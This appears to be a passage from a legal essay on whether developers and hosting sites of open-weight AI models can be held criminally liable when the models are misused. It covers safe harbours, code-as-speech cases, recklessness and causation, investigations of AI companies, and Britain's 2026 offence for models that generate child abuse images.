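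Enforcement is weaker, and not only at Hugging Face. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* describes a Stanford and Indiana University study of the "bounties" that Civitai's users offered one another for content. Most requests were for small add-on files that teach an existing model to produce something new, and the site sold some made specifically for deepfake pornography despite banning it.

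A European court could decide that a site offering bounties for commissioned models plays an active role and provides more than passive storage, particularly if the site takes a share or promotes the requests. In the United States, the nearest case concerns EZ Lynk, which Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes as a kind of app store for files that customise vehicles. The government alleged that many of these files disabled emission controls. In August 2025 a federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 at the start of the case, because the complaint alleged that EZ Lynk had worked closely with the files' creators. Sites that also run models on their own servers, as both Hugging Face and Civitai do, face the problem in *Bouck* whenever the output is unlawful.

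Moderators can check a photograph by looking at it, but a weights file is a list of numbers, and running a suspected abuse model to check it would be a crime in many countries. In practice, they have to judge by the file's name, description, sample images and reputation. Software does some of this work, and *Bouck* suggests that a company cannot claim ignorance on that basis. When Meta said that no human had reviewed the advertisements, the judge answered that Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman criticises the judge for not considering when a machine can be said to know something.

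### A model left up for a month

Suppose a child-protection charity writes to a hosting site about a modified image model. The charity identifies the file, quotes a description that promises images of children, and links to a forum where offenders recommend it. An employee acknowledges the letter, but nobody follows up, and the file stays online for a month while thousands of people download it.

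In the United States, Section 230 does not bar federal criminal prosecution, but a prosecutor would have trouble finding a crime that fits the release of a model. Federal law punishes distributing child abuse images, which it defines to include stored data that can be converted into a picture. Congress had ordinary image files in mind. A model may be able to generate such pictures, but it does not contain any particular one unless it has memorised its training images. Judges are wary of stretching criminal statutes, so they might not apply the definition to a model.

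The prosecutor could instead charge the site with aiding the users who made images. This case would be stronger than the one against Cox, because the letter described a file built for a single crime, while internet access has many uses. But a month of neglect is weak evidence that anyone at the site wanted those users to succeed. An internal message proposing to keep the file because it brought in visitors would be stronger evidence, and so would a series of ignored letters.

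If the page showed sample images, the site's position would be much worse. Federal law requires a site that knows of apparent child abuse images to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for a knowing and wilful failure to do so. Victims can also sue over a failure to report, despite Section 230. In *Doe v. X Corp.* (2025), two boys said that Twitter had taken nine days to remove a sexual video of them after learning of it. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the company from claims that it should have taken the video down, but not from the claim that it had failed to report it promptly.

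State prosecutors would have to argue that the site helped create the model, because FOSTA does not cover abuse images as such. Morgan Lewis' *State Attorneys General Escalate Online Platform Scrutiny Over CSAM* (2026) reports that state prosecutors are nevertheless looking beyond individual offenders to platforms and AI developers.

In the EU, the site would lose its exemption within days. The charity's letter is enough for a diligent company to see that the file is illegal, at least where national law prohibits distributing such a model, and a month is too long to count as acting quickly. The site would also have had to alert the police if the letter led it to suspect a crime threatening someone's safety. Regulators can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act. If the uploader had trained the model on photographs of a real child, the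 family could also rely on *Russmedia*.

Even if the site loses the exemption, prosecutors would still have to prove a crime under national law. In Germany they could use the lower standard of intent and argue that whoever read the letter accepted that people would use the file as advertised. The CyberBunker judgment helps them because this site's staff knew what kind of crime the file served. It also helps the defence, because CyberBunker's operators had promised to keep customers online and hidden from the police, while this site only failed to act. The employee who read the letter and set it aside is at greater legal risk than an executive who never saw it.

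The charity might also write to the developer of the original model. The developer has no exemption to lose and cannot delete a file that somebody else uploaded, but it can ask the site to do so. It would also have received a specific warning about its model, which prosecutors could cite if it published another one.

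## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Congress created the American safe harbours and can narrow them, as it did with FOSTA, so a constitutional defence would protect a developer much better. The First Amendment bars the federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech, and since the 1990s American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. If publishing weights is speech, a prosecutor or licensing agency would have to justify the restriction in court, and some laws would fail.

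Judges first decide whether the First Amendment covers an activity. If it does, they ask what the law targets. A law that targets what people say must usually survive strict scrutiny, and few laws do. A law that targets something else and restricts speech only incidentally faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without restricting much more speech than that interest requires.

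### Encryption programs and DVD locks

In the 1990s, American export rules covered strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the paper describing it. Source code is program text that people can read, and software turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. In 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. They expressed no opinion on object code. The third judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The ruling has no legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then settled.

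Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read either. But it left a lower court to decide whether the export rules on encryption survived intermediate scrutiny.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that decrypted DVDs. Copyright law bans distributing such tools. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other. It upheld the ban anyway, because the law applied to the program's "capacity to instruct a computer" and not to anything the program expressed.

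According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), *Bernstein* established only that something can be speech even though it is code, although people often sum up these cases as "code is speech". None of the three cases produced a lasting judgment striking down a restriction on software.

### Files that print guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files with which a 3D printer can make gun parts, including an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents code that "may be used to program" a printer to produce a firearm. The company sued and lost. On 12 February 2026 Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, that the First Amendment can cover code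 but that courts cannot assume it does. Whoever claims the protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A judge should look at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything

Purely functional code gets no protection. Krause rejected the comparison with sheet music because a score cannot carry out a task by itself. She also wrote that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

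The Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files are speech, because the company had described them too vaguely and declined an offer to add detail. The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. It points out that incitement and threats also have practical effects, yet the Supreme Court treats both as speech and then asks when a government may punish them. It adds that a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test within about two weeks. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey initially chose not to respond, the Court asked for a response on 24 September, and the state filed one on 25 November. The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

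Krause also rejected the argument that "may be used" is too vague for a criminal statute. She reasoned that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, whatever else the file can do. The same wording would be clear enough in a law about AI, but a ban on publishing any model that "may be used" to write ransomware would apply to nearly every capable model, including the one in release A. Whether the First Amendment covers weights would therefore matter a great deal.

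### Numbers that nobody reads

Most of the Third Circuit's factors weigh against treating weights as speech. Anyone with a little training can follow a short program in source code, but Rozenshtein notes that even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at a list of weights. People publish them mainly so that computers can run the model. Lawfare's 2024 article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes weights, since an automated process produces them. On this view, publishing weights is more like distributing a machine than distributing a description of one. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that a padlock is the best possible explanation of how that padlock works. If that were enough to make the padlock speech, every object would be speech.

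Researchers do study weights, however, using software. Rozenshtein considers a related argument, that weights are scientific data, and replies that most people use them to run a model. His reply is sound for the company in release A, whose users mostly want a working model. It is weaker for the graduate student who publishes a model with its refusals removed, along with measurements of how easy they were to remove, because the student is reporting a finding to other researchers and the weights are evidence for it. Since the Third Circuit's test considers purpose and audience, the First Amendment might cover the student's file but not an identical one uploaded by the modifier in release C.

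Another argument is that developers exercise editorial judgment when they decide what a model will say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to show as editorial judgment. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) makes the same argument about AI companies' decisions when they select training data and choose what a model should refuse. Paradis (2024) also draws on *Moody* and considers the First Amendment questions urgent for language models. The argument is plausible for a developer that has thought hard about what its model should say, but it applies equally to the modifier in release C, since removing refusals is also a choice about what a model will say. At most, the argument shows that the First Amendment applies, and a court would still have to decide what the government may punish.

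Others deny that the choices are expressive. A 2024 Lawfare article points out that developers build general models to produce almost anything, including factual claims and opinions that nobody at the company holds. Salib (2024) rejects the assumption that a model's output must be somebody's protected speech.

The best argument for protection rests on the rights of users. A language model writes text, unlike the disc-unlocking program in *Corley*, and Americans have a constitutional right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The right to receive information matters here because many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and the Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American who wants to download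 their models might still have a claim. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, though he notes that most people use models through companies' servers.

Whether a restriction is constitutional would then depend on its purpose. Even the sceptics writing in Lawfare agree that a law banning a model because it criticised the government would be unconstitutional. A ban on publishing models that can break into hospital networks unaided concerns what the model does, and *Corley* would support it. A ban on models that give instructions for making a pathogen falls between these two cases, because the model's dangerous function is to supply information. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the Commerce Department that the department might have to tailor any restrictions on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

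### Garcia and the chatbot

Only one prominent ruling has addressed language models directly. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbot version of a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment bars such claims, as it has barred similar ones against makers of films and games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the company had listed similar media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage".

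Conway did let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) finds this odd, since the company was not the listener and had not made clear whether it claimed to be the publisher. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It does not bind other judges, and it concerns a company that ran its own model. A developer of open weights could cite the part about users' rights, but it would first have to explain what its file communicates, and Character Technologies failed to explain this even for its chatbot's text.

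### Speech that helps a crime

A ruling that the First Amendment covers publishing weights would not end the case, because people commit many crimes with words. In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse in Maryland, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual sold by Paladin Press. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a ruling on the constitutional question alone, Paladin stipulated that it had intended would-be murderers to use the book and had known that they would.

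In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit. The judges thought a jury could infer the publisher's intent from the book's detail and marketing, even without the stipulation. But they warned that the First Amendment might forbid liability when a publisher merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

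*Paladin* is the closest precedent for release C. The publisher's only contact with Perry was filling his order, and the modifier has no contact with the people who download his file, but both offered their product for use in a crime. The stipulation makes the case a weaker precedent against defendants who deny criminal intent, though the modifier would have difficulty explaining away his advertisement.

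Congress drew a similar line in 1999. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who distributes information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction, if they intend it to further a federal crime of violence or give it to someone they know intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The section does not cover ransomware. If a court treated a model that can explain bomb-making as "information" about bombs, a developer that published it for everyone would commit the first offence only if it intended the model to further a violent crime, and the second only if it knew that a particular downloader planned to use it for one.

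The Supreme Court stated the same principle more generally in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from immigrants by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. A jury convicted him of encouraging illegal immigration, among other offences. He argued that the word "encourages" would also make it a crime to tell a grandmother she should stay in the country. The Court upheld the statute by reading it to cover only those who intentionally solicit or facilitate particular illegal acts. It held that the Constitution does not protect speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act.

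*Paladin* and *Hansen* undercut Van Valkenburgh's claim that the protection for publishing code does not depend on intent. They also show why a speech defence adds little against an ordinary accomplice charge, because the First Amendment no longer helps a defendant once prosecutors have proved purpose.

The defence could matter far more if prosecutors used an offence that requires only recklessness. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment sets a minimum mental state for punishing threats, even where a state's law requires less. By analogy, the company in release B could cite the warning in *Paladin* and argue that its knowledge of the earlier attacks is not enough to punish it for publishing a successor. But that argument is available only if weights are speech. If they are not, someone who publishes a ransomware handbook would have stronger constitutional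 protection than someone who publishes a model that writes the ransomware. That difference would be strange but defensible, because a handbook is useful only to someone who understands it.

### How the judge answered Roman Storm

Storm raised a speech defence before his trial, where a jury convicted him on one charge. Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2024) reports that Judge Failla rejected the defence in an oral opinion on 26 September 2024. She accepted that writing code can be expressive, but distinguished this from using code "to direct a computer", according to Blockworks' *Judge rules Tornado Cash is not protected under the First Amendment*. She also said the government's interest in stopping money laundering and sanctions evasion was "wholly unrelated" to suppressing speech, as The Block's *Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm to face trial* reports. Her reasoning follows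 *Corley* and would also apply to weights.

Her other answer would be harder to apply to the company in release A. She refused to accept that prosecutors were charging Storm "merely for writing code", because the indictment also covered his help in running a website and a business. The company's whole alleged crime is publication, so a prosecutor could not point to other conduct to avoid the speech question.

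### Licensing before, punishment after

A speech defence would not help the modifier in release C, but it could help the company in release B against a recklessness charge. The company in release A does not need one under current accomplice law, but might need it badly if Congress or a state punished the publication of capable models regardless of the developer's intent. Hosting sites have a related protection under *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court held that Los Angeles could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book he had not looked at, because booksellers would then sell only what they had read. A site that knows what a file is cannot rely on that case. None of these arguments would help a defendant in a French or German court.

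Licensing raises a different problem, since it stops publication before any court has found a crime. American judges are especially suspicious of such restraints on speech. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship law in 1965, it required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves to ban a film, and bear the burden of proof. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) notes the objection that a licensing scheme is unconstitutional if it leaves officials unchecked discretion without adequate safeguards. Defense Distributed tested this principle in an earlier dispute, after the State Department told it in 2013 to take its gun files down under the export rules, but the case settled before any court resolved the question.

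If weights are not speech, a licensing agency would need little more than a rational reason for refusing permission. If they are, a court's decision could depend on the agency's procedures. Vagle wants protections in any licensing regime, which might include published limits on particular capabilities, a short deadline, and a quick appeal to a judge at which the government has to justify its refusal. Limits based on what a model can do in a test would be easier to defend than limits based on the opinions it expresses. The 2024 Lawfare article argues that even a lenient court would reject a regulator that turned down safety certificates without reading them or set a standard designed to be impossible to meet. A genuine safety standard would not be unconstitutional merely because some open models could not meet it.

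The federal government has no general licensing scheme for such a challenge to target. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes an executive order that rejects any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Export controls could still require permission for particular models, which would put a developer of open weights in much the same position as Bernstein, although weights are far harder to read than his code.

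## Recklessness, and proof that the model caused the harm

A speech defence matters most if prosecutors stop trying to prove that a developer wanted a crime to happen. When people die after someone misuses an open-weight model, a state prosecutor can charge the developer with manslaughter for publishing the model, instead of charging it as an accomplice. The prosecutor then has to prove recklessness rather than intent, so this is the most promising route for those who think publication itself can be wrongful. But a manslaughter conviction also requires proof that the defendant's conduct caused the death, whereas an accomplice only has to have helped, even slightly.

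### Knowing of a danger and going ahead

In most American states, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustified risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Whether a risk is substantial depends on both the likelihood and the size of the possible harm. Whether it is justified depends on the benefits, which is why a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient is not reckless. A developer would argue that its model's benefits to hospitals and programmers justify the risk of releasing it.

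In 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana, and the three teenagers in the Pinto died when the car's fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew about the flaw in the tank and chose to save money. A jury acquitted the company in 1980. Indiana had made reckless omissions punishable as homicide only 41 days before the crash, so the trial focused on whether Ford should have warned owners or repaired the car in that time, and the judge excluded many documents about the design. Ford had already announced a recall. A similar limit would defeat a case about open weights, because a developer can do so little after release, so prosecutors would have to treat the release itself as the reckless act.

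Forty years later, Arizona prosecutors did not even charge Uber after one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe in March 2018. A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Federal crash investigators later reported that Uber's software had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. In a case about a misused model, the person who most directly caused the death would be a criminal who meant to do harm, so prosecutors would have even less reason to charge the company that distributed the model.

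In the California case *People v. Knoller*, Marjorie Knoller's two dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals about 30 times. Neighbours and professionals told her to muzzle and train them. She admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them, yet she kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour in 2001. A jury convicted her of murder as well as manslaughter. The trial judge thought murder required her to know that death was highly probable, and an appeal court thought a risk of serious injury was enough. In 2007 the California Supreme Court rejected both positions and held that she had to be aware that she was endangering someone's life. The trial court then reinstated the murder conviction.

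The warnings in Knoller's case were about two particular animals, and she could have muzzled them the same day. Jennifer and James Crumbley had warnings about their 15-year-old son, who shot dead four pupils at his high school in Oxford, Michigan, in November 2021 with a pistol his father had bought four days earlier. On the morning of the shooting a teacher found his drawing of a gun and a bleeding body, with the words "help me". The school called his parents in, but they did not take him home or mention the pistol. In 2024 separate juries convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, and a judge sentenced each to 10 to 15 years in prison. Michigan law required gross negligence, a standard close to recklessness. The parents also had a legal duty to control their child, but a developer has no such duty to control the people who download its model.

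### Investigations of AI companies

Florida's investigation of OpenAI has gone further than any other known criminal inquiry into an AI company over a user's violence. It concerns an April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI replied that the answers were available in public sources.

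Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, relies mainly on accomplice law. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). But a chatbot cannot be convicted, so prosecutors need to find a guilty state of mind among OpenAI's staff. They subpoenaed the company's organisation charts, its policies on users' threats and its rules for reporting crimes to the police. Some of Uthmeier's remarks sound more like a recklessness case. He said people should be held accountable if they knew that "this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and carried on for profit (quoted at greater length in Liberty Nation's *Did ChatGPT Aid and Abet a School Shooter?*). But recklessness requires a substantial and unjustified risk, which is much more than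 a risk that something "might" happen.

Florida has also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which alleges that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September 2026, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). His office's criminal inquiry was still open that month and was examining how much executives knew (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). He also proposed new criminal penalties for any company that, in CBS News' words, "owns, controls or distributes" an AI product that takes part in a crime (*Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*).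 The word "distributes" could cover a company that only publishes weights.

In Canada, OpenAI had a more specific warning. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The authorities said she had planned the attack with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI had banned her account months before the attack for breaking its rules. CP24's *BC pursuing legal action against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026) reported that the company considered telling the police but decided not to, and that Altman later apologised. OpenAI said that its reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", and that it learned only after the shooting that she had opened a second account. In July the police said the criminal investigation was still active and that they had not ruled out charges. B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation* (2026) does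 not mention OpenAI.

OpenAI's knowledge of that one user is closer to what the Crumbleys knew than to what Ford knew. It knew this because it could read her conversations, whereas a developer of open weights cannot read conversations with a model running on someone else's computer.

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to AI companies about gun violence. The recipients included Meta and DeepSeek, which both publish weights as well as running chatbots. According to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors want chatbots to refuse to explain how to build untraceable guns and to switch to a crisis procedure when a user who talks about firearms seems violent or suicidal. They also want staff to review risky conversations and refer serious threats to the police. A developer can do neither for a model that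 other people run, but prosecutors could later cite the letters to show that it knew of the danger. The three cases described in the letters all involved people using ChatGPT or Character.AI, which their makers run themselves, rather than a published model.

### Would it have happened anyway?

To convict someone of causing a death, a prosecutor normally has to show that the victim would not have died without the defendant's conduct. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Experts thought the heroin had contributed, but they could not say that he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to impose the longer sentence that federal law sets for a dealer when death "results from" the drug. The case interpreted a single statute, but courts commonly apply the same test in homicide cases.

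Deaths from ransomware are hard to fit to this test even when the defendants are the attackers. In September 2020 an attack shut the emergency department of the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide inquiry but dropped it two months later after concluding that she would probably have died anyway. In 2025 a London hospital trust linked a patient's death to an attack on a company that processed blood tests, but the delayed result was only one of several contributing factors, which is not enough under *Burrage*.

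In a case against a model's developer, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the model caused the attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that a gang attacks 100 hospitals with a newly published model and breaks into 18, including every hospital it could have broken into without that model. It would have broken into 6 with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, and into 15 with rival models that it could already download. The prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that AI had tripled the number of break-ins, but only 3 of the 18 would have failed without this developer's model.

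If a patient dies at one of those 18 hospitals, and nobody knows anything else about the attack, the chance that it would have failed without the new model is 3 in 18, or about 17 per cent. Comparing the model only with search engines and ordinary tools raises the figure to 12 in 18, or 67 per cent. That might be enough in a civil case, but it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The developer faces more legal risk if its model is well ahead of its rivals. If the rival models could have broken into only one of the 18 hospitals, the figure would be 94 per cent. Such a lead may not last long, since competing developers often publish models of similar ability within months.

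Evidence about the particular attack could be much more useful than averages. For example, the gang's computers might show that it had failed for a week with another model and broken in on the day it switched, but investigators would have to find those computers first.

The prosecutor could also object that the rival models should not count, because the gang did not use them and a murderer cannot defend himself by proving that somebody else was waiting to shoot the same victim. The objection is reasonable, but it fits a supplier less well than a killer, because a supplier changes only what is available to the criminal. If the criminal could already get something as good for free, the supplier has changed very little. OpenAI's answer in Florida relies on the same idea. Courts have not yet decided the point for AI models.

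### The criminal's own decision

Even if the attack would have failed without the model, the gang chose to carry it out. Common-law courts have traditionally held that a free and informed decision by another adult breaks the chain of causation. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied that rule in finding a man not guilty of manslaughter after he prepared a syringe of heroin for an adult who injected himself and died.

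American courts are more flexible and often ask whether the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable. In 2023 a Michigan appeals court used that test to let the Crumbleys' case go to trial. Their son had committed the shooting, but a jury could find that his parents should have foreseen it. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual.

German law goes further, because a person can be convicted of negligent homicide for carelessness alone, which is easier to prove than recklessness. In July 2016 a gunman murdered nine people in Munich with a pistol he had bought through a darknet forum. In 2018 a court in Karlsruhe sentenced the forum's operator to six years in prison for aiding illegal arms sales and for negligent homicide. The operator had not known about the gunman's plan, but the forum had a section for weapons, and the court considered it foreseeable that a buyer who avoided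 every legal check might kill someone.

This precedent applies less directly to the developer of a general-purpose model, because selling pistols anonymously is illegal in Germany whatever the buyer does next, whereas publishing weights is generally lawful. A German prosecutor would first have to show that the developer had breached a duty of care.

### What a developer can foresee

Any developer of a capable open model would find it difficult to say in 2026 that it did not expect criminals to use it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in its mid-2026 hacking tests. A developer can therefore see roughly what its model will make possible by looking at how people already misuse closed ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released closed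 models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developer of an open model that reaches the same level has therefore had notice of the danger.

Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open text models that people have trained to disable safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, so image model developers have known about this particular crime for years.

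Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence, from security analyses by AI companies, that malicious actors and groups linked to governments use AI tools in real cyberattacks. Prosecutors could cite such findings to show that a developer knew about the risk. But AI companies mostly see how people use the models they run, so a defence lawyer could reply that the findings show criminals have sources of AI help other than open-weight models.

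### Precautions as the standard of care

Whether a developer departed grossly from proper conduct depends partly on what precautions it could have taken. Casper and colleagues review the main options, including filtering biological material out of the training data, which has greatly reduced what some models know about dangerous biology. One filtering method needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. But filtering failed when other researchers tried it on gpt-oss. Nobody yet knows whether it can remove the skills needed for hacking without removing those needed for defence, so a prosecutor in a ransomware case would find it hard to call filtering an obvious precaution.

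Testing modified versions is easier to insist on. Before publication, a developer can train a copy of its model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and learn what a criminal could make it do. It can also release the model in stages, starting with a limited group, and change its plans if they find something alarming. A use policy takes little effort to write, but a ransomware gang will ignore it. In court, the policy would mainly be useful as evidence of what the developer wanted, and it would be weak evidence if the developer had done nothing else.

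These practices could become the standard of care without any legislation, because jurors would compare a defendant with other companies. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of those commitments were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Civil courts do not always accept common practice as sufficient. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the owners of two tugs at fault for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the forecast, even though few tug owners then supplied them. But a criminal jury is much less likely to call conduct a gross departure when most of the industry does the same.

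A company that promises a precaution in writing and then skips it is in a worse position than one that follows a weak common practice, because the promise shows that it knew about the risk and thought the precaution was feasible. Small developers could reasonably object to being judged by the testing budgets of OpenAI or Meta, though their claim to leniency would be weaker if their model were very dangerous.

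### Releases A and B again

The company in release A knows that somebody will misuse its model, but it took precautions before publishing and has received no report of a crime. A prosecutor could argue that misuse of a popular model is practically certain rather than merely a risk. But carmakers are also practically certain that people will die in their cars every year, and nobody prosecutes them for that alone. Just Security concludes that awareness of general risks or possible misuse is unlikely to make a developer criminally liable. The jury's acquittal of Ford supports that view, since prosecutors had accused the company of knowing about a specific defect.

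In release B, the police and a security firm have told the company that criminals are using its earlier model to attack hospitals, and shutting down a hospital obviously endangers lives. These warnings are more specific than knowledge of a general risk, but less specific than those in Knoller's case, because the company does not know which hospital will be attacked next or by whom. In Just Security's example, a developer at risk must also have refused "feasible, widely recognized safeguards". Delaying publication would count for more here than better refusal training, which the gang could remove. The company could have given the successor to hospitals' security teams first and published it after they had used it to find and fix weaknesses, much as Z.AI gave vetted partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. It did not, so a jury could find it reckless.

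The prosecutor would probably still fail to prove causation. The gang already had the earlier model and would have gone on using it, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the attack that led to the death would have failed without the newer model, and that the patient would otherwise have lived. In an American court, the prosecutor would also have to persuade the jury that the gang's decision to attack did not break the chain of causation. The police reports would help with this, because they made another attack foreseeable.

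The company's own test results could change this. Suppose the company tested the successor before publishing it and found that it could break into a common hospital records system, which neither the earlier model nor any rival could do. If the gang then used the successor to break into that system and a patient died as a result, the test results would show both what the company knew and why the attack succeeded.

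## Offences and duties written for AI developers

An accomplice charge requires proof that a developer wanted a crime to succeed, and a manslaughter charge requires proof that its model caused a death. A legislature can create offences that require neither. Britain has made it a crime to create or supply a model for making child abuse images, regardless of what anyone later does with it. The EU, California and New York impose duties on developers before and after a release and can fine those who don't comply. Several members of Congress want new kinds of liability, largely because of what OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

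### Britain's offence for image generators

In Britain, making or sharing a computer-generated child abuse image was already a crime, but the model that produced it was lawful. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

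Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the term covers a file of model weights and a small add-on file that enables an existing model to depict a particular child. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is also guilty.

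Under the British offence, prosecutors do not have to show that anybody used the model, whereas an American prosecutor who charges a modifier as an accomplice has to connect an anonymous download to an actual crime. Knowingly keeping a copy is also illegal in Britain. A person charged with possessing or supplying a generator has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people working to prevent or investigate crime, but there is no general defence for research.

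Hosting sites get more protection. A site that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly once it does know. This resembles the EU's exemption for hosting companies, but a site that loses the British protection can be charged with a crime that fits its conduct. American prosecutors would struggle to find such a charge for the site that left an abuse model up for a month after a charity's letter, whereas British prosecutors could charge a British site that did the same with possessing or supplying the model.

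Anyone who tests whether an image model can make child abuse images risks making one, which is a crime. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets ministers write defences for testers they have authorised. These could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the British technology department's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (DSIT, 2025). The power to write these defences has been in force since 29 June 2026. The offence itself had not come into force by late August, and ministers choose the date.

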